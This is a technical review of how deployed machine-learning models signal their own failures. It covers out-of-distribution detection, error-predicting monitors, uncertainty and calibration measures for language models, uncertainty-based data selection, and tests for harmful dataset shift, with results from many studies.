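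Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure disagreement among models that all fit the training data. Li and colleagues object that collecting more familiar data leaves fewer such models, so disagreement shrinks on every input. With unlimited images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, the models would agree even on an image of a ship. They tested this by putting a Bayesian last layer on a fixed network and training that layer on these three classes. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model. Disagreement in a full ensemble may shrink more slowly than in this experiment, because its members also learn different features. Still, a retraining loop that keeps adding familiar data would gradually weaken its own warning signal.

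Another method is to add an "unknown" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This method works if someone can predict what kinds of unknown inputs will appear.

Larger models trained on more varied images improve detection, but slowly. Even the largest model tested, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, had over 5% error from features that the linear classifier could not separate. Some of the biggest improvements occurred because the models had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the supposedly new classes.

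Generative models seem better suited to the problem, because they learn how probable each input is under the training distribution. But an operator wants the probability that an input came from somewhere else, which also depends on what the other source looks like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data that follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If both sources are equally common, the odds that a value x is unfamiliar are

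exp(2x − 2)

These odds are about 7.4 at x = 2 but only 0.0025 at x = −2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives both values of x the same density, so it has to flag both or neither. A very inaccurate model centred far below zero ranks all the values correctly, because its density falls steadily as x rises.

A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, was trained on ImageNet. It often reconstructed photographs of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. Its loss was therefore useless for detecting textures as out-of-distribution, but it detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well.

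Generative scores can do better in a narrower field. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested scores with a model that classified EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal. A generative method called SITN detected OOD recordings well, while softmax confidence did so poorly. Among familiar recordings, confidence was much better at indicating where the model made errors, except at the very highest confidence levels, and SITN revealed little about those errors. The study recommends using the generative score to reject unfamiliar recordings and confidence to judge the rest.

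### Predicting errors instead of origin

The main reply to Li and colleagues is that an operator needs to know whether the model's answer is wrong, not which distribution the input came from. Guérin and colleagues, who define a monitor's task as detecting wrong answers, compared six monitors across 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset. The monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection, so an engineer who picks one from an OOD benchmark may miss the one that detects errors best.

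A language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It then accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, which Li and colleagues count as missed OOD inputs. But these pairs use the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of them correctly. If the aim is to predict errors, flagging those would have caused false alarms. Doubt about a photograph with two valid labels is also less of a fault under that aim, since the network may well choose the label that the annotators did not. The dogs are a problem whether the aim is to detect OOD inputs or to predict errors, because the network labels them as cats and the scores look normal.

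Zimmermann and colleagues trained Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), the monitor described earlier, to predict errors from examples of them. They used about 64,000 photographs, labelling each one "unsafe" if a pedestrian detector had missed someone in it. For each photograph, KGFP takes the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general vision model trained on images without labels. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training aligns the lists for safe photographs and separates them for unsafe ones. Two random lists of this length are almost always close to a right angle, which counts as unsafe, so KGFP should raise an alarm when the features make no sense.

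The table shows the share of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted. Each monitor's threshold allowed 5% false alarms on familiar photographs and stayed the same for the unfamiliar images, which showed cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | Trained on misses? | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
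| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, DINO features | Yes | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Ordinary classifier, both sets of features | Yes | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| KGFP | Yes | 84.5% | 34.2% |

Training the monitor on labels for the detector's misses helped little unless the monitor also used the detector's own features. With both, even an ordinary classifier came within a point of KGFP, so most of the improvement comes from the labels and features together, and little from comparing angles.

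KGFP helped much less on unfamiliar styles, where it raised the share of people found by 5 points, compared with 20 on familiar photographs. The nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no labels, did nearly as well on those styles and beat KGFP on handmade objects. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar styles, but its results show 34.2%. Weather was the most relevant of the six styles for a car, and KGFP raised the share from 66.1% to 71.4% in that category. A monitor trained on past misses is evidently much better at detecting similar failures than new kinds.

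This monitor also requires the car to run DINO alongside the detector. Retraining the detector changes which people it misses, so engineers would then need to collect new labels and retrain the monitor too. For monitors that learn only from the training set, Guérin and colleagues suggest the easier step of leaving out training images that the network gets wrong. This raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

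### New kinds of familiar things

A classifier can also fail on inputs that do belong to its classes. One that learned "big cat" from a few species may fail on another, even in a clear photograph. Unlike the dog among cars and trucks, the new species has a correct label available. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* tested this by training classifiers on broad categories with only some of their subtypes, then testing them on the others. Its largest test used 25 ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held back. The two BREEDS tests also used ImageNet photographs, and the iNaturalist test used species within 25 biological orders.

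| Test | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

These figures are for ResNet-50, except those for CIFAR-100, which are for the smaller ResNet-18. The pattern was the same in all five types of network tested. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist and by 29 to 40 points on the other datasets, but confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points.

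Image corruption, such as noise or blur, lowers confidence more than unseen subtypes do for the same loss of accuracy. To match the accuracy loss from unseen subtypes, the study applied 15 kinds of corruption to images of the seen subtypes and estimated the strength needed for each. On the ImageNet categories, confidence fell by 18.6 points with corruption and 10.8 with unseen subtypes. An engineer who used corrupted images to learn what a fall in confidence means could therefore badly underestimate the accuracy lost to unseen subtypes. Scaled in proportion, the 10.8-point fall would suggest that accuracy had dropped by about 18 points, when it had dropped by 30.

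The results behind these averages differ widely between categories. The classifier had trained on three kinds of big cat, and its accuracy fell from 96% on those to 5% on other kinds, where its calibration error was 81 points. It had trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy on new kinds was still 96%. Training on more subtypes seems to help even without more images. When the number of subtypes rose from one to four but the number of training images per category stayed the same, the gap in calibration error between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23.

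OOD scores were poor at detecting unseen subtypes. The Mahalanobis distance ranked them as slightly more familiar than seen ones, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.47. This fits Li and colleagues' first premise, since a network can learn to recognise "big cat" without representing the differences between species. With the threshold set to flag 5% of seen subtypes, softmax confidence flagged 12% to 16% of the unseen ones on ImageNet and BREEDS, and 6% on iNaturalist. Confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones among the unseen subtypes, with an AUROC of 0.78 on the ImageNet categories, down from 0.93 on seen subtypes.

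### Whether recalibration helps

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before the softmax function. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence without changing any answer. Engineers choose the temperature using labelled images that the network did not train on. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, a temperature chosen using seen subtypes reduced the calibration error on unseen subtypes from 21.7 points to 17.8 on the ImageNet categories, and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. A temperature chosen using labels from the unseen subtypes reduced their error to between 2 and 5 points, but raised the error on seen subtypes to about 10. To use both temperatures, the operator would need to know which images show unseen subtypes, which the scores detect poorly.

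Starting from a network that had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes helped more with detection, raising the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.45 to 0.75. The gap in calibration error between seen and unseen subtypes also fell, from 19.2 points to 12.8, but the network was still overconfident.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a wider range of remedies on 420 models and eight tasks, with shifts that included unseen subtypes, new hospital scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. For single models, the most effective remedy was to add unrelated images when recalibrating. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, and this improved calibration under shift even for tasks such as reading mammograms. The method resembles outlier exposure,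 but temperature scaling does not change the model's answers, so it cannot reduce accuracy as outlier exposure can.

Averaging three models also improved calibration with every recalibration method used. Ensembles can therefore give more accurate confidence even if Li and colleagues are right that disagreement between the models is a poor test of whether an input comes from the training distribution. But adding the texture photographs often made ensembles' calibration worse, and recalibrating each model before averaging worked better than recalibrating afterward. The best results came from ensembles of models that had started from large pretrained networks. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar images, so operators may get less accurate confidence while their data stay the same.

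## Warning signals in language-model answers

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and a training set that its engineers can usually inspect, but the operator of a large language model rarely has either. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from much of the internet. They then adjust it in post-training, using example answers, human preferences and tasks whose results a program can check.

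An operator who asks whether a question is out-of-distribution must therefore specify the distribution, since the web text, example answers and practice tasks used in training all differ. Few operators can search any of them, and even a perfect search would not always settle the matter. A question about an obscure court case shares its vocabulary and format with countless legal pages, although perhaps none of them contains the answer. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, argue that pretraining on the web supplies so much knowledge that post-training mainly steers behaviour. If so, few questions are new to a language model in the way that a fox is new to a classifier of dogs and cats. Operators mostly measure the model's uncertainty about its answer instead.

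### Five measures of doubt

| Signal | How software computes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Probabilities, one answer |
| Entropy along the answer | Measure the spread over possible next tokens at each position | Probabilities of many candidate tokens |
| Agreement between samples | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Text only, several answers |
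| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Text only |
| Activation classifier | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Access to the model's internals, labelled examples |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. It also depends on wording, because probability is split among different ways of saying the same thing. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) correct for this when the answer must be one of a few labels by dividing the answer's probability by the total for all valid labels. If "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the corrected confidence in "yes" is 0.75. For open questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the same way. Over seven tasks, the correction raised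 the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.54 to 0.75 on one small model, but made no difference on another.

Some operators cannot obtain these probabilities. In tests reported in *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Claude models returned none. Operators can still use the confidence a model states in its text. According to work cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), this stated confidence tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a further bias in models tuned to follow instructions, which are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the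 user supplies it.

### Five answers, grouped by meaning

Repeated sampling also needs only text, but the software has to decide which answers agree. Semantic entropy groups them by meaning. In the procedure that *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes, the software samples several answers, puts two in the same group if each implies the other, and computes the entropy over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a simple version in which the probability p of each group is its share of the answers, and the entropy formula is the same as for class probabilities.

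Suppose someone asks when a town's museum opened, and the software samples five answers.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | "1998"; "It opened in 1998"; "The museum opened its doors in 1998" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1989 | "In 1989" | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2001 | "It has been open since 2001" | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The last column adds up to an entropy of 0.95 nats. The maximum for five answers is ln 5, or 1.61, so the model leans towards 1998 but with considerable doubt. Software that compared the exact wording would count five different answers and report the maximum. Answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. "In the late 1990s" would therefore form a fourth group, because 1998 implies the late 1990s but not the reverse.

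Sampling five to ten answers multiplies the computation needed for each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reduces this by training a classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity. But with either method, low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If all five answers had been 1989, the entropy would have been zero even though the answer was wrong.

### Early commitment and accumulating doubt

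Thoria and colleagues studied when such failures become detectable. They had models reason step by step through school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems. At each token they computed five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the gap between the two likeliest tokens. They took the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and over the full text. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these values whether the final answer was wrong. They evaluated the classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises its precision as it catches more of the failures. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC about equal to the failure rate.

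In 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, the classifier did best with only the beginning of the text. Thoria and colleagues interpret this as early commitment, in which the model settles on a wrong approach and then continues with little uncertainty. The later tokens dilute the useful signal. With Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the PR-AUC was 0.43 using the first 256 tokens but 0.37 using the full text.

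In the other nine combinations, doubt built up throughout the answer, and the full text generally worked best. For Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the full text gave a PR-AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the first 128 tokens. A monitor could therefore stop an answer after a few hundred tokens in the first kind of failure, but would have to wait for the end when doubt builds up gradually.

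Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, and the other three were close to zero. This count overstates the evidence, because they classify a combination as early commitment when some early window beats the full text, so the 14 successes in that group follow largely from how the cases were sorted. Some of the 23 cases are also parts of one dataset split by difficulty. Without the split for Gemma on competition mathematics, the count is 17 of 20. The average gain from using the early window was only 0.013, and for most of the 14 the uncertainty interval included zero.

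The pattern also varies by task. Qwen3.5-2B showed the early-commitment pattern on both mathematics sets and the science questions, but the accumulating-doubt pattern on programming. An operator would therefore need labelled failures from the actual task to find out how much text to use.

A model that commits to an answer early may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, making agreement between samples misleading. Thoria and colleagues tested this on the science set with three models and 15 answers per question. Agreement predicted failure much better than doubt within a single answer, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, but these gains were within the margin of error. If early commitment were the main weakness of sampling, the combination should have helped most on Gemma, the model that committed early, but Gemma had the smallest gain.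 Doubt within a single answer was more useful for reducing sampling costs. Skipping repeated sampling on the 30% of questions where Gemma was most confident missed no failures that sampling would have caught.

### A classifier on the model's activations

A model's internal activations can also contain a different answer from the one it writes. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested this in *Legible Failures* with prompts that paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. For each of 16 models, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the correct action word from the activations at the end of the prompt. In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe found the correct word in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random.

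Their warning signal combines the probe's confidence with whether the probe and the model agree. The score is

c = probe confidence × (+1 if they agree, −1 if they disagree)

and a low score suggests an error. Averaged over the 16 models, its AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence without the sign had no measurable advantage, since a probe can be confident and right while the model's output is wrong.

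Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes for six models and tested them under three separate shifts: new nouns and action words, ordinary prose as the distracting text, and a different amount of interference. The probe score beat the model's own confidence on all six models under each shift, by 0.100 on average. When they combined two shifts, the probe score still beat confidence on five models, but on OLMoE-1B-7B it fell below confidence by 0.081 with new words and prose, and by 0.149 with new prose and interference. OLMoE's probe had also shown the smallest advantage before any shift, at 0.018, so it was already a doubtful choice.

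These shifts are relative to the few hundred prompts used to train the probe, regardless of what text the language model was trained on. An operator with such a probe can therefore define "unlike the training data" much more clearly.

The results come from an artificial task with one-word answers. Before any shift, the probe scored only 0.025 higher than entropy over the possible words, which requires no probe, and the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. The shift tests compared the probe only with the model's confidence, so they don't show whether the probe would beat entropy under shift.

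### Failures that users do not signal

User complaints may supplement these scores, because a user may notice an error that the model stated confidently. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined how often users indicate that something went wrong. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude marked 62,557 as failures.

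| Did the user signal the failure? | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No | 49,368 | 79% |
| Yes | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not complain about the reply. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that drew no complaint fell to 50%. That is probably a fairer estimate of how often users stay silent when they could object, but a monitor based on complaints would still miss half the failures.

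In one common type of failure, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the model states something false in a confident tone and the user accepts it. In another, the silent mismatch, the model gives a plausible answer to a different request from the one the user intended. Potts and Sudhof did not measure token probabilities, so their study cannot show how many of these failures an entropy score would catch. Silent mismatches are hard for any such score to detect, because a model that misreads a request the same way each time can give five consistent answers that are all useless to the user.

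Complaints also give a skewed sample of failures. They were most over-represented in software development, where users can often see that code does not work, while silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. An operator who retrained on complaints alone would collect too many coding errors and too few failures from creative writing.

The labels are uncertain. A second AI annotator agreed with the first on 94% of conversations when both worked from a shared summary of tags, but on 86% when both read the conversations. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original single prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still unsignalled. The drop in failures is informative, but the lack of signals is not, because no user saw the new answers.

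### How post-training changes confidence

A confidence threshold works only while the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same, and post-training can change that relation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered directly, even at the smallest sizes. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could step-by-step reasoning, which left the pretrained models underconfident.

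Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to what each training method rewards. A model trained to predict the next token scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it can push the probability of an answer with only a slight advantage close to 1. To test this explanation, they further trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, using three methods on the same seven tasks: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

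| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC, right vs wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The supervised result is strong, at least on tasks the training covered. The paper's abstract claims that GRPO degraded reliability, but in these figures AUROC barely changed and calibration error fell slightly. Because the starting model had already undergone reinforcement learning, the experiment is better evidence that supervised training can repair calibration than of what damaged it.

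Supervised training made the model's confidence more useful for deciding whether to look up a document before answering a trivia question. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After the training, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. An operator could then choose a threshold in between that, for example, gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the lookups.

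Reinforcement learning does not have to produce overconfidence if the reward takes confidence into account. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and the actual result, left the model well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks similarly favour guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. An operator who retrains a model by any method should expect to reset its confidence thresholds.

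### Choosing fine-tuning data by uncertainty

Training language models on the examples with the lowest model confidence has mostly not improved them faster than training on a random selection. Faster improvement would be expected if low confidence indicates where a model is weak.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared five difficulty scores for selecting training examples, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection often matched or beat the best score. They then measured coverage by clustering the training examples and comparing each selection's distribution over clusters with the full set's. The more the two distributions differed, the lower the accuracy tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Difficult examples tend to resemble one another, so a selection made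 up of them leaves out much of the task.

Pandia and colleagues also tried choosing one example from each cluster, ignoring difficulty. The table shows results on a mixed collection of 50,000 training examples. The knowledge test covers 57 subjects, and the programming test allows ten attempts per problem.

| Selection | Knowledge, 5% of data | Knowledge, 25% | Programming, 5% | Programming, 25% |
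|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 61.6 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Highest perplexity (least probable answers) | 61.0 | 61.7 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Random | 61.2 | 61.7 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 62.6 | 62.6 | 31.8 | 40.2 |

How the data were selected barely affected scores on the knowledge test, but random selection clearly beat both uncertainty scores on programming. Selecting by cluster beat random selection with 25% of the data, but not with 5%. Four of the five difficulty scores require training on the whole labelled set first, so they cannot reduce the cost of labelling.

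Oh and colleagues tested uncertainty as a way to select training data when the labels are preferences between two answers. Their method picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers that differed most in the model's implied reward. It gave no reliable gain over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It did seem to stabilize one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, some of its runs collapsed, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the automated judges, whereas accuracy hardly changed with selected pairs. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

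Smaller text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, entropy was the best of four selection methods in 11 of 12 comparisons, but no method reliably beat random choice. More elaborate measures sometimes do better. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026) scored examples by how consistently they would change an ensemble of small models. The examples selected this way matched or beat random subsets in most evaluations. *CircuitLens* (2026) used a score based on internal activity and reports gains of up to 2.9% with a diverse pool of problems, but no detectable effect with a narrow one.

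Uncertainty has a clearer role in reinforcement learning, where the model learns by comparing several attempts at one problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. With a failure rate d, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is d(1 − d), which is 0.25 when half the attempts fail and 0.09 when 90% do. *DARE* (2026) therefore samples problems of medium difficulty most often, while keeping some easy and hard ones. The failure rate has to be estimated from a limited number of attempts, and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that which problems were labelled too hard to learn depended heavily on the measurement method.

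Most of these experiments select from a pool that already resembles the test data, so a random sample works well. But if an operator is looking for a rare failure among millions of conversations, a random sample might contain hardly any examples of it.

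## Detecting that a whole stream of data has become harmful

Retraining changes a model's answers to every later input, so operators usually base the decision on a batch of inputs. Confidence scores vary from input to input even when nothing has changed. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over n inputs has a standard error of 0.2/√n, which is 0.063 for 10 inputs and 0.014 for 200. A fall of 0.05 in average confidence would be hard to distinguish from random variation with 10 inputs but fairly clear with 200. Larger batches take longer to collect, and a ward that admits 20 patients a day needs ten days to fill a batch of 200.

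A bigger batch makes an operator surer that the data have changed. It doesn't settle whether the model has got worse.

### Why a certain shift may do no harm

*When to Trust a PFN* gives an exact formula for the accuracy that a shift costs, provided the live data contain no kind of case that was impossible in the reference data:

accuracy lost = E[(r − 1) · e]

E is the average over the reference data. The error e is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, and r is a case's frequency in the live data divided by its frequency in the reference data. Where the model is right, r has no effect, so a shift in the data matters only if it moves cases into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes.

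Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 5% of frames in sun or under cloud, and on 45% of dark frames.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Dark | Frames with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| After a cloudy month | 25% | 70% | 5% | 7% |
| After the evenings draw in | 60% | 25% | 15% | 11% |

The cloudy month changes 45% of the stream, and any reasonable test would detect it, but the failure rate stays the same. All the harm comes from the darker evenings, which change only 10% of the stream.

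The same happens with real data. In one dataset in *When to Trust a PFN*, the task is to predict whether a person has a high income, and the shifted data contain a larger share of women, fewer of whom have high incomes. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points because "low income" was the right answer more often, but 12 of the 15 existing detection scores compared still raised an alarm on practically every batch.

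The change can also be in an input the model ignores. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a linear model with three inputs whose target depends on only two. The third input can drift by any amount without affecting the predictions, but a test on that input will detect the drift with growing certainty as data accumulate.

### Comparing inputs or outputs

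The oldest methods compare a live batch with a reference batch using a two-sample test. The test computes a distance between the two batches, then estimates the probability of a distance at least that large if both came from the same source. It raises an alarm if that probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one variable at a time and uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions as its distance. Kernel tests compare many variables at once. A classifier test trains a second model to tell reference inputs from live ones and checks whether it does better than chance on examples it has not seen.

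Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 examples with two independent inputs and 50,000 in which the same inputs had a correlation of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no difference in either input, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. They found very strong evidence of a difference when they compared Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. But the target was the product of the two inputs in both cases, so the rule the model had learned still held. Their method detects a change in how the model uses its inputs, which doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate.

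Other tests, such as black-box shift detection (BBSD), compare the model's outputs. BBSD checks whether the predicted class probabilities have the same distribution on live data as on reference data, so changes in an input that the model ignores don't affect the test. *When to Trust a PFN* evaluated an output test of this kind and a kernel test on the inputs, using batches of 128 and thresholds set for 5% false alarms on unshifted data. The output test detected 88% of harmful batches on average but also flagged 53% of harmless ones. The kernel test detected 94% but flagged 83% of harmless ones. The output test is therefore better for an operator who can't tolerate constant false alarms.

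### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

Average confidence gives an operator something more useful than a yes or no, namely an estimate of the live accuracy. If a model were perfectly calibrated on the live data, its average confidence would equal its accuracy there. Most models are a little off, so the operator measures the gap on labelled reference data and assumes that it stays the same:

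estimated live accuracy = reference accuracy − (reference confidence − live confidence)

For example, a model might have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88 on reference data. If its confidence falls to 0.78 on live data, its live accuracy can be estimated as 0.88 − (0.90 − 0.78) = 0.76 without labelling any live cases.

Now suppose a second stream on which confidence stays at 0.90 while accuracy falls to 0.60.

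| | Confidence | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 0.90 | – | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| First stream | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Second stream | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The second stream raises no alarm because confidence has not moved, but the accuracy estimate is 28 points too high. The estimate assumes that confidence exceeds accuracy by the same amount on live data as on reference data. This assumption holds for the first stream but not the second, and the operator can't tell from confidence alone which stream they have.

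The assumption is often only partly true. For the unseen ImageNet subtypes described earlier, the formula would have given an accuracy of 79.9%, but the actual accuracy was 60.7%. An operator would have received an alarm but would have estimated the drop in accuracy at about a third of its true size.

### Disagreement between models

A third family of methods applies the idea behind ensemble disagreement to whole batches. If other models that fit the training data disagree with the deployed model on much of a live batch, the training data provides little support for the deployed model's answers there.

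*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which trains a small ensemble to keep agreeing with the deployed model on the training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the live batch. Detectron raises an alarm if the ensemble can disagree more on the live batch than on familiar batches. Each check requires the training data and further training. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose, and a small device may not have the computing power.

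*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-step method that avoids both.

1. Train. The engineers give the network a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a range of plausible logits for each input instead of one fixed set. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability over that range.
2. Calibrate. D3M draws a batch of familiar inputs that the network did not train on. For each input it samples logits from the range, turns them into probabilities, and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. This gives one alternative set of answers for the batch. D3M produces 5,000 such sets, computes the share of inputs on which each differs from the model's own answers, and records the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 familiar batches.
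3. Deploy. D3M computes the same maximum disagreement for a live batch of the same size. It raises an alarm if the result reaches a chosen quantile of the 1,000 recorded values, such as the 90th percentile for a false alarm rate of about 10%.

D3M picks classes at random in the second step because sampled models that differ only in their last layer mostly agree with one another. It picks a class for each input independently, so without any temperature adjustment, the chance that a pick differs from the model's answer is one minus the model's confidence. The maximum disagreement then depends only on the confidence values in the batch. With ten inputs at a confidence of 0.90, the largest disagreement among 5,000 sets is usually five or six out of ten. At 0.70 it is usually eight or nine. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.90 contributes as much as a right one, so D3M in this form would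 not flag the second stream above, as long as the individual confidence values were spread as before.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. For Camelyon17, a set of lymph node tissue images, the model trained on slides from three hospitals and the live data came from another. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, but many classifiers do slightly worse on it. For the heart disease data, the training patients were from Cleveland and Hungary, and the test patients were from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table gives the share of shifted batches that raised an alarm.

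| Method | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs | Heart disease, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |
| Detectron | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.04 |
| Output-shift test (BBSD) | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Classifier test on inputs | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

Both disagreement methods detected far more than the output test from so few inputs. Detectron did better than D3M in all three columns, so the reason to choose D3M is its convenience. No method was best on every dataset, and the classifier test was nearly useless on photographs but best on the heart data.

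For D3M, the spread between runs matters as much as the average. An operator trains the model and calibrates the monitor only once, and with a standard deviation of 0.33 between runs on the heart data, that one monitor might detect nearly every bad batch or only a third of them. Its average detection rate was 0.38 with 10 heart patients, 0.25 with 20 and 0.69 with 50, so doubling the smallest batch didn't help. Detection was much more reliable with 200 inputs, where the rate was 0.99 on both the heart data and CIFAR-10.1, with a spread of 0.01.

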